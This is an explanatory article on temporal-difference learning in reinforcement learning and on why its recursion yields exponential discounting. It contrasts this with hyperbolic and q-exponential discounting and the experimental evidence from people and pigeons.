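# Reward discounting in temporal-difference learning, and whether it can be non-exponential

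## What are temporal-difference learning and discounting?

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a method for learning to predict future reward from experience. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the part of computer science that studies learners guided only by a numerical reward. A TD learner corrects each prediction using the next one, without waiting for the final outcome. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) explains the idea with a weather forecaster who estimates, every day of the week, the chance of rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecaster says 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional learner waits until Saturday, then raises or lowers Monday's estimate depending on whether it rained. A TD learner raises its estimate for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's estimate is available.

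People used TD learning before there was a theory of it. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel's checkers program adjusted its rating of one board position using its rating of the next. When ACM (2025) gave Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, it named TD learning as their foremost contribution. A current textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), still teaches the method in the same form.

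Discounting means giving a delayed reward less weight than an immediate one. Standard TD learning discounts exponentially, so each step of delay removes the same fraction of the remaining value. People and animals often choose as if they discounted hyperbolically, with each step removing a large fraction at first and a smaller one later. The question is whether a TD learner can also discount hyperbolically, and how that would affect its behaviour.

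### A tone and a drop of juice

A monkey hears a tone and, three steps later, gets a drop of juice. A step can be any fixed length of time, say one second.

Reinforcement learning describes this as a chain of states, where a state is the situation at one step. The four states here are the tone, the first pause, the second pause and the juice. Each state has a reward, which is 1 for the juice and 0 for the others. An action is anything the monkey might do, such as pressing a lever or sitting still, and a policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. The juice arrives whatever the monkey does, so we can ignore the policy for now. The learner has to find the value of each state, which is the total future reward it can expect from there, with less weight on delayed rewards.

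The discount factor, written γ (gamma), sets how much less a delayed reward is worth. Exponential discounting multiplies the reward's value by this fixed fraction for each time step of delay. If γ = 0.9, the juice is worth 1 when it arrives, 0.9 one step earlier, 0.81 two steps earlier and 0.729 three steps earlier, at the tone.

The learner knows none of these numbers at the start. It keeps an estimate V(s) for every state s, sets them all to zero, and after each step applies one rule:

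V(s) becomes V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the learner is leaving, r is the reward it received there, and s′ is the next state. The sum r + γV(s′) is a slightly better estimate of the value of s than V(s), because it includes one step of real experience. The bracketed term is the TD error, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. The learning rate α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that error the learner corrects in each update.

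With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the estimates at the end of each trial come out as follows.

| After trial | Tone | First pause | Second pause | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.450 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.137 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.969 |
| Many | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

On the first trial, no values change until the juice. There the TD error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the learner adds half of it to the juice state's value. On the second trial, the second pause leads to a state worth 0.5, so its error is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 and its value rises to 0.225. Value moves back one state per trial, reaching the first pause on trial three and the tone on trial four. The estimates then settle towards the correct figures in the bottom row.

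The TD error also moves, having first occurred at the juice. Once learning is complete, the juice produces no error because the learner fully expects it. If the tone comes without warning, out of a background state worth nothing, the error occurs at the tone instead and equals 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.66. If the juice then fails to come, the error at that moment is −1. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, recount how physiologists found much the same pattern in the firing of dopamine neurons in the monkey midbrain, which is why a rule from computer science matters to the study of animal choice. The TD error is one formal version of what neuroscientists call a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal obtains or newly expects and the reward it expected before.

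*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, compares the TD rule with Monte Carlo learning, which waits until the trial ends and then moves the value of every state towards the discounted reward that actually followed. Monte Carlo learning would be quicker in the juice example, giving the tone a value of about 0.36 after a single trial, but there the juice always arrives. TD learning can do better when outcomes vary. In Sutton's own example, long experience of a board game has shown that one position loses nine times in ten. A player reaches that position from a new one and, this time, goes on to win. A learner that looks only at outcomes rates the new position as a winner, whereas a TD learner makes the better inference that it is bad, because it led to a position that usually loses. The TD rule also needs no memory of the whole trial, since every correction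 involves only two neighbouring states.

### Two curves

A discount function D(t) is the weight given to a reward that arrives after delay t, with D(0) = 1. Exponential discounting uses D(t) = γ^t. In the juice example, γ = 0.9, so D(3) = 0.9³ = 0.729.

Discounting can keep the total reward finite in a task that never ends. A learner that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has an infinite total without discounting, but a total of 10 with γ = 0.9. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) also interpret γ as the probability at each step that the episode continues. A distant reward then counts for less because the episode may end before the learner can collect it.

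Hyperbolic discounting has the form D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply value falls. The table compares a hyperbola with k = 1 per day and an exponential with γ = 0.8 per day. (A wider family, the q-exponential, contains both shapes.)

| Delay in days | Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.125 |
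| 12 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.032 |

Both curves start at 1 and fall towards zero, flattening as they go. The hyperbola falls steeply in the first day or two and then has a long, shallow tail. The exponential falls more gradually at first, drops below the hyperbola between day 11 and day 12, and is nearly zero by day 30. The two can be hard to tell apart by eye over a short range, but on a logarithmic vertical axis the exponential becomes a straight line while the hyperbola still bends.

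The bend reflects how much value one extra day of delay removes. Under the exponential, each day leaves 80% of the previous day's value. For the hyperbola with k = 1, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) calculate in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that the first step of delay leaves only 1/2 of the value, while the tenth leaves 10/11. Waiting from today until tomorrow therefore reduces the value much more than waiting from the ninth day until the tenth.

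### Changing one's mind

Under hyperbolic discounting, a choice between two rewards can reverse when both are delayed by the same amount. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per day values 6 units of reward in 1 day at 6/2 = 3.0 and 10 units in 3 days at 10/4 = 2.5, and so chooses the smaller, sooner reward. Adding four days to both delays keeps the two-day gap between the rewards, but 6 units in 5 days are now worth 6/6 = 1.0 and 10 units in 7 days are worth 10/8 = 1.25, so the discounter chooses the larger reward.

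After those four days pass, the person who planned to wait for the 10 faces the original offer and takes the 6, even though the rewards are the same and the person has learned nothing new. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, meaning that the choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one changes as both get closer. In this example, the switch happens when the smaller reward is two days away and the larger is four days away, because both are then worth exactly 2.0.

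An exponential discounter never reverses its preference like this. It compares 6γ with 10γ³. Adding four days to both delays multiplies both values by γ⁴, which doesn't change which is larger, and the same holds for any number of days. With γ = 0.8, the larger reward wins in both the near choice (5.12 against 4.80) and the far one (2.10 against 1.97). With γ = 0.7, the smaller reward wins both times (4.20 against 3.43, then 1.01 against 0.82). This property is called time consistency, meaning that a plan that looks best now still looks best later if the chooser has learned nothing new. Fedus and colleagues credit the economist Robert Strotz with showing in 1955 that, among discount functions that depend only on the delay, only the exponential has this property.

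People's preferences between delayed rewards do reverse in experiments. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (Kirby and Herrnstein, 1995), 34 of 36 participants switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as the delays to both shrank. *Temporal Discounting and Preference Reversals in Choice Between Delayed Outcomes* (Green and colleagues, 1994) reported the opposite switch with hypothetical sums of money. People who had chosen the smaller, earlier amount switched to the larger, later one when the researchers added the same delay to both.

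Such results do not prove that discounting is hyperbolic. Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill (2022) point out in *In search of the preference reversal zone* that exponential discounting also predicts reversals if small rewards lose value faster than large ones, as they do in a number of human studies. In the example above, if γ is 0.70 for the 6 units and 0.74 for the 10 units, the smaller reward is worth more in the near choice (4.20 against 4.05) but less in the far one (1.01 against 1.22). A reversal does rule out a single exponential curve for all rewards, which is what a standard TD learner has. The hyperbola is a convenient description with a mixed record, and Newall and Peacey (2026) note in *It will be worth it, in the end* that many laboratory results on human choice do not fit it.

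### Predicting and choosing

The learning rule produces an exponential discount curve because it passes value back from each state to the one before, but choices often fit a different curve. The problem isn't limited to this simple rule. According to Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, most reinforcement learning methods that estimate values depend on a recursion, a formula that calculates the current value from the value one step later, and this recursion fails under the non-exponential discounting common in human preferences.

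How serious that is depends on the learner's task. In a prediction problem, such as the tone and juice example, the policy is fixed and the learner only has to estimate how much discounted reward will follow from each state. Hyperbolic values are well defined there. With k = 1 per step, the juice is worth 1/4 at the tone, 1/3 at the first pause, 1/2 at the second and 1 on arrival. No single γ relates each of these values to the next, so the ordinary TD rule will not learn them, but a learner could in principle estimate them another way.

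In a control problem, the learner must also choose its actions. The most familiar TD method for this is Q-learning, which *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning* (Barfuss, 2021) presents in its usual form. The learner keeps a separate value for every action in every state. Where the prediction rule uses the value of the next state, Q-learning uses the value of the best action available there. This assumes that the action the learner will judge best when it reaches the next state is the one it would now choose for that state.

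The assumption holds for an exponential discounter but not for the hyperbolic one. Suppose the hyperbolic discounter is again five days from the 6 units and seven days from the 10, and must choose on day four. Today it prefers to wait for the 10, but on day four it will prefer to take the 6. Today's state is worth 1.25 if the learner can commit to waiting and 1.0 if it cannot. The value therefore depends on whether the learner will act on today's preference or day four's, which accurate prediction alone cannot settle. Moghimi and colleagues conclude that a policy based only on the current state cannot capture such reversals, so the learner needs one that also takes account of how much time has passed.

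## Why does the standard rule give exponential discounting?

In the juice example, a fully trained learner values the tone at 0.729, which is 0.9³. This power builds up because the learner multiplies by 0.9 each time it compares a state with the next one along the chain. It never calculates the power directly or counts the steps to the juice.

### Unrolling the recursion

Learning settles when the TD error averages zero. The value of each state then equals the reward there plus the discounted value of the next state. If V(t) is the value of the state at step t and r(t) is the reward there,

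V(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1)

The same equation holds one step later, so we can replace V(t+1) with r(t+1) + γV(t+2):

V(t) = r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²V(t+2)

Repeating the substitution gives

V(t) = r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + γ³r(t+3) + …

Each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ, so a reward n steps away has weight γⁿ. When the next step is random, the first equation holds on average and is called the Bellman equation. In *General non-linear Bellman equations*, van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019) regard this exponential weighting as a limit on what the standard equation can model.

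Only exponential discounting fits an equation of this form. Suppose a learner weights rewards by some function D of their delay from its current state, and its values always obey V(t) = r(t) + cV(t+1) for one constant c. If the only reward is 1 and is n+1 steps ahead, its value is D(n+1) now and D(n) one step later. The equation therefore requires D(n+1) = cD(n) for every n. Since D(0) = 1, D(1) = c, D(2) = c² and D(n) = cⁿ, which is exponential discounting with γ = c. The hyperbola with k = 1 fails because c would have to be 3/4 at the tone, 2/3 at the first pause and 1/2 at the second.

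The constant can even be a complex number. In *Predicting Periodicity with Temporal Difference Learning*, De Asis, Bennett and Sutton (2018) used complex discount factors, so the weights on future rewards rose and fell like a wave but were still powers of a constant. They trained a TD learner on a small grid where the rewards alternated between 1 and −1, and the values it learned reflected the alternation.

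### What a constant factor makes possible

With a constant factor, the learner can store one number per state, because the value of the next state summarises everything it needs about the future. If γ = 0.9 and the next state is worth 0.5, the current one is always worth 0.45 when there is no reward in between. Hyperbolic values lack this property. Take k = 1 and two states, one with a reward of 1 a single step away and the other with a reward of 2 three steps away. Both states are worth 0.5. One step earlier, the first reward is two steps away and worth 1/3, while the second is four steps away and worth 2/5. A learner that has stored only 0.5 for each state cannot tell which value is right, so no formula, even a non-linear one, can compute the hyperbolic value from that number for every possible sequence of rewards.

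The learner can also update after a single transition. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that the recursion lets algorithms update values independently of the time span involved. Each update takes the same small amount of computation whether the reward is two steps ahead or two thousand.

A third benefit is a guarantee that learning converges. If we update any two sets of estimates for the same states, replacing each estimate with the reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, the rewards are the same in both sets and cancel when we compare them. The remaining gap at each state is γ times the average gap at the states that can follow it. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the largest gap shrinks to at most γ times its old size. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction.

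Suppose one of the two sets contains the true values, which the update leaves unchanged. Each update then multiplies the largest error in the other set by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, an error of 10 falls to at most 9, then 8.1, and is below 1 after 22 updates. There can be only one set of true values, because the update would have to bring two different sets closer together while leaving both unchanged. A TD learner samples one transition at a time instead of updating every state at once, but van Hasselt and colleagues note that a contraction is enough for convergence under standard assumptions. Roughly, the learner must keep returning to every state and gradually lower its learning rate. The guarantee is simplest for a learner that stores a separate value for each state. A neural network that estimates values for many states together can need further conditions.

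De Asis and colleagues add up the rewards directly to prove that the true values exist. If no reward is larger than 1 and γ = 0.9, everything from step 50 onwards contributes at most 0.9⁵⁰/0.1, or about 0.05, so the sum converges.

Hyperbolic discounting has no such guarantee over an unlimited future. Its one-step discount factor approaches 1 as the delay grows, so no fixed fraction below 1 bounds the error at every step. Moghimi and colleagues therefore begin their treatment of general discounting with tasks that end at a known time, where the learner can work backwards from the last step.

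### The economists' version

Paul Samuelson introduced the same formula to economics in 1937, decades before TD learning. He weighted utility, the satisfaction a person gets from income or consumption, by e^(−πt), where π is the discount rate and t is the delay. This is γ^t with γ = e^(−π). Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson was trying to measure utility and produced a theory of choice over time along the way. Samuelson made the rate constant "for simplicity" and thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. But he noticed that a person with a constant rate would make the same spending decisions whether discounting from the start of the period or from the present moment.

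Strotz (1955) turned that observation into a theorem in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He asked when people who can revise a spending plan at any time will keep to it. His example is a choice in 1956 of how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958. Under a hyperbola with k = 1 per year, the two years have weights of 1/2 and 1/3 in 1956, a ratio of 3 to 2. In 1957 the weights are 1 and 1/2, a ratio of 2 to 1. Someone who divides $100 in proportion to the weights will therefore plan to spend $60 in 1957 but end up spending $67. With an exponential factor of 0.8, the ratio is 5 to 4 in both years, and the person spends $56 as planned.

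For a plan to survive every such review, the passage of time must multiply the weights on all future dates by the same number. Tomorrow's valuation of the future is then a rescaled version of today's, so the two rank every plan in the same order. Only exponential discounting meets this condition, and Strotz called it the "harmony case". The TD recursion relies on the same condition, because a TD learner takes the next state's value, with delay counted afresh from there, and multiplies it by one constant to get its contribution to the current value. Strotz supposed that most people are born giving extra weight to the near future and learn to plan consistently.

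*Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) showed that a few simple postulates about preferences over endless series of consumption imply impatience, at least for broad classes of such series. One postulate was stationarity, which *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) states precisely. If two series begin with the same consumption, dropping that first item from both and moving everything else one period earlier must leave the preference between them unchanged. The hyperbolic discounter who preferred 6 units in one day to 10 in three violates this condition, because adding four empty days before both options reversed the choice.

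Stationarity leads to a recursion, but not necessarily to a constant discount factor. *Maximizing Stationary Utility in a Constant Technology* (Beals and Koopmans, 1967) writes the utility of a consumption path as a function of the first period's consumption and the utility of the rest of the path. Exponential discounting is the linear case, where total utility equals the utility of the first period plus a constant times the utility of the rest. This is the Bellman equation with utility in place of reward. In the wider family, which *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (Koopmans, 1975) mentions in a footnote, the discount rate can vary with the consumption path. A person with such preferences can still be time-consistent, since at each point along the best path, the remainder is still the best way to continue. Strotz's result is narrower because it concerns weights that depend only on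 delay.

To get a constant factor, Koopmans also had to assume that trade-offs between the first two periods don't depend on later consumption. Bleichrodt and colleagues repaired some technical faults in his proof and showed that this condition, stationarity and some more technical conditions are together equivalent to constant discounting. All of these conditions concern preferences at a single moment. They imply time consistency if the person applies the same preferences afresh at each later date.

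### Putting a hyperbola into a single step

The discount factor appears in only one place in the TD rule, so an obvious way to make the learner hyperbolic is to put a hyperbolic factor there. With k = 1, that factor is 1/2. The table shows what happens if the learner multiplies by 1/2 at each step and the juice is worth 10.

| State | Steps to juice | Hyperbolic value | Value from repeated halving |
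|---|---|---|---|
| Juice | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Second pause | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| First pause | 2 | 3.33 | 2.5 |
| Tone | 3 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The last column is exponential discounting with γ = 1/2. The learner restarts the hyperbola at every state, so it applies the steep first step each time and never reaches the flatter part of the curve.

*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) shows the same fault with states that can last more than one step. It describes a ten-step wait in two ways, as one state lasting ten steps and as a chain of ten states lasting one step each. The wait and the reward are identical, so the discounting should be too. An exponential learner with γ = 0.9 leaves 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the reward's value in both cases. A learner that applies a hyperbola with k = 1 to each state leaves 1/11 of the value over the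 single long state but only 1/1,024 over the chain, about 93 times less. In the paper's simulations, the directly hyperbolic learner discounted hyperbolically over the single state and exponentially over the chain.

The discrepancy can change a choice. Suppose a learner chooses between a reward of 1 after one step, worth 1/2, and a reward of 10 after ten steps. If the ten-step wait is one state, the larger reward is worth 0.91, so the learner waits. If the wait is ten states, the larger reward is worth less than 0.01, so the learner takes the smaller one. A programmer could therefore reverse the choice by dividing the same wait into more states. Kurth-Nelson and Redish left open whether anything similar happens in animals, and suggested testing it by joining several delays end to end. The directly hyperbolic rule predicts much steeper discounting over the joined delays than over one unbroken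 delay.

### Reasons to discount at all

One reason to discount is that the episode may end before a delayed reward arrives. This justifies a constant discount factor only if the hazard rate, the chance per step that the reward becomes unavailable, is constant. If the chance of losing the reward were 1/2 in the first step, 1/3 in the second and 1/4 in the third, the chance that it was still available after each step would be 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which are the hyperbolic weights for k = 1.

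In an endless task, the total reward stays finite only if the weights fall fast enough. Weights set by a constant discount factor below 1 do, but hyperbolic weights fall too slowly. With a reward of 1 at every step, the hyperbolic total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which passes 10 after 12,367 steps and grows without limit. Some other non-exponential weights keep the total finite, such as 1/(1 + t)², which gives about 1.64 for the same rewards.

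A more practical reason to discount is that distant rewards are noisy. Moghimi and colleagues note that discounting reduces the variance they contribute, and that learning can become slow and unstable when γ is close to 1. If the reward at each step varies independently with a variance of 1, the discounted total has a variance of 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 5 for γ = 0.9 and 50 for γ = 0.99. Reducing the variance doesn't require a constant factor either, since the hyperbola with k = 1 gives a variance of 1.64 in the same setting.

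Engineers often discount to make learning easier, even when they care about the undiscounted total. Van Hasselt and colleagues observe that a somewhat short-sighted policy can be much easier to learn and not much worse in practice, because the learner can look further ahead as it moves forward. Here γ is a tool for learning, and nothing about the task makes exponential discounting the correct choice.

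The remaining reasons concern why a chooser might value a reward more if it comes sooner. Kurth-Nelson and Redish point out that an early reward can be invested. At a constant return of 5% a year, a payment due in a year is worth 1/1.05 of the same payment today, and each further year of delay multiplies its value by the same fraction. People may also prefer to have things sooner, but that preference need not be exponential unless they must also be time-consistent. The mathematician Frank Ramsey objected on ethical grounds to giving future utility less weight, whereas Koopmans thought that planners should first see what a given discount rate would lead them to do.

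Of these reasons, only a constant hazard, a constant rate of return or a demand for time consistency leads specifically to a constant discount factor. The case for a constant γ in TD learning rests mostly on its computational benefits.

### Discount factors that depend on the state

Moghimi and colleagues cite work in which the discount factor varies with the state. A learner might use a factor of 0.5 on entering a dangerous place and 0.95 on entering a safe one. The recursion still works, and the weight on a reward becomes the product of the factors along the way. Two rewards after the same delay can therefore have different weights if different states come before them.

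This flexibility alone does not produce hyperbolic discounting. In the juice example, we could choose factors of 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2 for the three steps, which give the juice its correct hyperbolic value in every state. But if another drop of juice arrives at the second pause, two steps after the tone, its hyperbolic weight at the tone is 1/3, while the factors give it 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. The factors were chosen for a reward three steps after the tone, and they give the wrong weight to a reward at any other distance.

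State-dependent factors do not cause preference reversals by themselves either. Strotz made a similar distinction using a glass of champagne on September 26. Someone may give that pleasure a particular weight because the day is a certain distance away, or because it is their birthday. Only the weight based on distance changes as the day approaches, so only that weight can upset a plan. A factor attached to a state is like the birthday weight, since it stays the same however far the learner is from that state.

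The learner could also include the time since the tone in each state. Discount factors of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, in that order, would then give every reward, including the extra drop, its correct hyperbolic weight as seen from the tone. But at the first pause the final juice is worth 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, whereas a hyperbolic discounter who started counting again there would value it at 1/3. The weights match the correct hyperbola only at the tone, because afterwards the remaining rewards keep the same relative weights they had there.

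## What shape does discounting take in actual choices?

Researchers infer a discount function from choices because they cannot observe it directly. They look for a sooner reward and a later one that a person or animal values equally. If someone is indifferent between 60,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in a year, the discount function at one year is about 0.6.

A single point like this fits both an exponential with γ = 0.6 per year and a hyperbola with k = 0.67 per year. The curves differ more at longer delays. On the exponential, 100,000 yen in five years is worth about 7,800 yen now, and on the hyperbola about 23,000.

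### Finding the point of indifference

One method keeps the later reward fixed and varies the immediate amount. In *A comparison between Tsallis's statistics-based and generalized quasi-hyperbolic discount models in humans* (Takahashi, 2008), participants chose between two hypothetical payments, 100,000 yen (about $1,000) after a delay or an immediate amount printed on a card. The experimenter turned over 27 cards, going down from 100,000 yen to 100 and then back up, and noted the amount at which the participant's choice switched in each direction. The average of the two amounts was the indifference point. Repeating this for seven delays, from one week to 25 years, gave Takahashi seven points to fit a curve to.

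The method assumes that 60,000 yen is 60% as valuable as 100,000, which may be wrong. If satisfaction grows with the square root of the amount, 60,000 yen gives 77% as much satisfaction as 100,000, and the discount function at one year is 0.77. This correction makes an exponential curve shallower but leaves it exponential, so it can't explain why measured curves aren't exponential.

Averaging is a bigger worry, because the average of several exponentials with different steepness is not exponential. A group could therefore look hyperbolic even if each member discounted exponentially. To avoid this problem, Joel Myerson and Leonard Green fitted curves to each person's choices between hypothetical sums of money in *Discounting of Delayed Rewards* (1995). The hyperbola still fit better than the exponential, and raising its denominator to a power improved the fit further.

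### Pigeons and the slope of a line

In discounting experiments, animals have to experience the delays. In *Preference Reversal and Delayed Reinforcement* (1981), George Ainslie and Richard Herrnstein let pigeons choose between a small amount of grain and a larger amount that came a few seconds later. The birds preferred the small amount when it was almost immediate. When the experimenters lengthened both delays by the same amount of time, the birds switched to the larger amount.

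James Mazur's *An Adjusting Procedure for Studying Delayed Reinforcement* (1987) used a test that reveals more about the curve's shape. Pigeons chose between two seconds' access to grain after a fixed delay and six seconds' access after an adjustable one. The adjustable delay went up by a second if a bird chose the larger reward on both free trials in a block, and down by a second if it chose the smaller reward both times. Eventually the delay settled around the point of indifference. Mazur repeated this with different fixed delays, which gave a series of matched pairs of delays.

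Call the smaller reward S and its delay d, and the larger reward L and its delay e. For an exponential discounter, indifference means Sγ^d = Lγ^e, which rearranges to

e = d + ln(L/S)/ln(1/γ)

The last term doesn't depend on d. However long the bird must wait for the smaller reward, it will accept the same number of extra seconds for the larger one, so a plot of e against d is a line with a slope of 1. For a hyperbolic discounter, S/(1 + kd) = L/(1 + ke), and so

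e = (L/S)d + (L/S − 1)/k

The longest wait a discounter will accept for the larger reward rises in a straight line with the delay before the smaller one. The slope is 1 if discounting is exponential and the ratio of the larger reward to the smaller if it is hyperbolic. Suppose the larger reward is worth three times the smaller. With γ = 0.8 per second, an exponential discounter will wait up to 4.9 seconds for it when the smaller reward is immediate and 14.9 seconds when the smaller reward is ten seconds away. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per second will wait up to 2 seconds and 32 seconds, respectively. Mazur's pigeons produced lines with slopes greater than 1, as hyperbolic discounting predicts.

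Exponential discounting can also produce a slope greater than 1 if small rewards lose value faster than large ones, because the slope is then the ratio of the two rates of loss. That explanation is unlikely for pigeons, because Green, Myerson and colleagues (2004) found no effect of amount on discounting in pigeons or rats. People do discount small sums more steeply, but this doesn't affect the card method, because every point is for the same 100,000 yen.

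### A family that contains both curves

The physicist Constantino Tsallis generalised the exponential function for use in statistical physics, and in 2006 Daniel Cajueiro proposed using it as a discount function. This q-exponential has two parameters:

D(t) = [1 + (1 − q)kt]^(−1/(1 − q))

The discount function 1/(1 + (1 − q)kt)^(1/(1 − q)) is the ordinary hyperbola, 1/(1 + kt), when q = 0. At q = 1 the exponent would require dividing by zero, but we can find the limit by writing n for 1/(1 − q), which makes the function 1/(1 + kt/n)^n. As q approaches 1, n grows without bound and the denominator approaches e^(kt), just as interest compounded more and more often approaches continuous growth. The limit is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−k).

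The table uses k = 0.1 per day throughout.

| Delay in days | q = 1 (exponential) | q = 0.5 | q = 0 (hyperbolic) | q = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| 10 | 0.368 | 0.444 | 0.500 | 0.577 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.028 | 0.091 | 0.218 |

The discount rate is the fraction of value lost per unit of time. The four curves start almost together because k sets this rate at zero delay. At delay t the rate is k/[1 + (1 − q)kt], which stays at k when q = 1 and falls with delay when q is lower. In Mazur's test the slope becomes (L/S)^(1 − q), so when the larger reward is three times the smaller, the slope is 1 at q = 1, about 1.7 at q = 0.5, 3 at q = 0 and 9 at q = −1.

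Takahashi therefore treats k as a measure of impulsivity and q as a measure of time consistency. Only q = 1 is fully consistent, and 1 − q measures the departure from consistency. But k and q do not completely separate the two traits. Takahashi's *A neuroeconomic theory of rational addiction and nonlinear time-perception* (2011) adopts a measure of inconsistency from the economist Drazen Prelec, which amounts to how fast the discount rate declines. For the q-exponential, this is k(1 − q)/[1 + k(1 − q)t], which depends on k as well as q. Someone with q = 0 and k = 0.01 per day is more inconsistent on this measure than someone with q = −1 and k = 0.001 per day, even though the first person's q is closer to 1.

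The same paper shows that the q-exponential is a relabelled version of the generalised hyperbola, 1/(1 + bt)^g. Setting q = (g − 1)/g and k = bg turns one formula into the other. A power of g = 1 gives the plain hyperbola, g = 2 gives q = 0.5, and g = 1/2 gives q = −1. This is the curve Myerson and Green had already fitted when they raised the hyperbola's denominator to a power. Evidence for the q-exponential is therefore equally evidence for theirs, and neither formula by itself reveals what produces the curve. (Takahashi's own suggestion is exponential discounting of a distorted sense of time.)

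### Extra weight on the present

Economists often use a simpler alternative called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson popularized in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). An immediate reward has a weight of 1, and a reward t periods away has a weight of βδ^t, where β and δ are both between 0 and 1. The first period of delay multiplies the reward's value by βδ and each later period multiplies it by δ, so the curve is exponential after the initial drop.

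With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 per day, 10 units in two days are worth 4.05, so a quasi-hyperbolic chooser prefers 6 units immediately. If both rewards are delayed by four more days, the 10 units are worth 2.66 and the 6 units 1.97, so the chooser prefers the 10. As Newall and Peacey note, the hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic models both predict such reversals. The quasi-hyperbolic chooser in this example prefers the 10 units until the 6 are available immediately, whereas a hyperbolic chooser can switch while both rewards are still in the future.

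Takahashi (2008) tested a smoother version, adapted from a brain-imaging study, that adds two exponentials:

D(t) = w·e^(−k₁t) + (1 − w)·e^(−k₂t)

A fraction w of the reward's value decays slowly with delay, and the rest decays quickly. After a long delay, the fast part is mostly gone, so the overall discount rate falls towards that of the slow part.

### Takahashi's fits

Takahashi, Oono and Radford (2007), in *Empirical estimation of consistency parameter in intertemporal choice based on Tsallis' statistics*, made what they believed to be the first estimates of q in people. Of 24 students at Hokkaido University, 19 had q = 0, one had q = 1 and the other four fell in between, with an average of 0.12 across all 24. They concluded that most people discount hyperbolically, but their fitting procedure did not allow q to go below zero. Any student whose choices were best fitted by a negative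 value would have been assigned zero, so there may be considerable variation among the 19 students with q = 0.

Later fits removed the restriction and produced negative values of q. In Takahashi's 2008 comparison, the median choices of 20 non-smoking students at the University of Tokyo gave q = −3.87. If k is a rate per day, the fitted curve implies that a reward delayed by a year keeps 73% of its value, and one delayed by 25 years keeps 40%. Under a plain hyperbola with the same initial rate, the figures would be 58% and 5%.

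That study compared the q-exponential with the two-exponential model using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. The q-exponential scored better on the group's median choices (116.2 against 121.4), but the two-exponential model scored better on individuals (an average of 129.4 against 132.9). The individual result matters more for how a person discounts, and it favours a sum of two exponentials over a single hyperbola-like curve. However, there were only seven indifference points per person, which is little data for fitting either model.

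Takahashi, Oono and colleagues (2008), in *Depressive patients are more impulsive and inconsistent in intertemporal choice behavior*, compared 29 patients with 15 healthy people. The q-exponential fit both groups better than the exponential or the hyperbola, as measured by AIC corrected for small samples. For gains, q was −0.21 in the healthy group and −2.43 in the patients, who also had a higher k. With delays in days, the patients' fitted discount rate is higher than the healthy group's for about the first year and lower after that. A single hyperbolic k for each group would not have captured this difference in shape.

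For losses, the patients' q was −72.5. Despite this extreme value, the fitted curve is almost flat after an initial dip, and a loss 25 years away keeps more than 90% of its weight. When people hardly discount at all, very different values of q fit their choices about equally well.

The same difficulty affects *Cultural neuroeconomics of intertemporal choice* (Takahashi, Hadzibeganovic and colleagues, 2009), which fitted choices by 27 American and 21 Japanese students about sums of around $100. For gains, q was 0.52 for the Americans and 0.78 for the Japanese. For losses, the Japanese k rounded to 0.0, so their q of 0.99 means little. The American data came from an earlier study by other researchers, and the paper did not test the q-exponential against other curves. Its positive q values also differ from the −3.87 found for Tokyo students choosing about a sum ten times as large. Estimates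 of q may therefore depend on the amount and the procedure as well as the person.

In *The Q-Exponential Decay of Subjective Probability for Future Reward* (2014), Takahashi, Tokuda and colleagues again found a much better AIC for the q-exponential than for its two special cases. This result is about how likely people think a delayed reward is to arrive, so it is not direct evidence about how they discount its value.

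Larger comparisons have not found a single best model. Daniel Cavagnaro and colleagues (2016) tested six models in *On the Functional Form of Temporal Discounting*, choosing each question to distinguish between the models as clearly as possible. Every model failed to describe some participants. Some people became more impatient as delays lengthened, which neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting allows.

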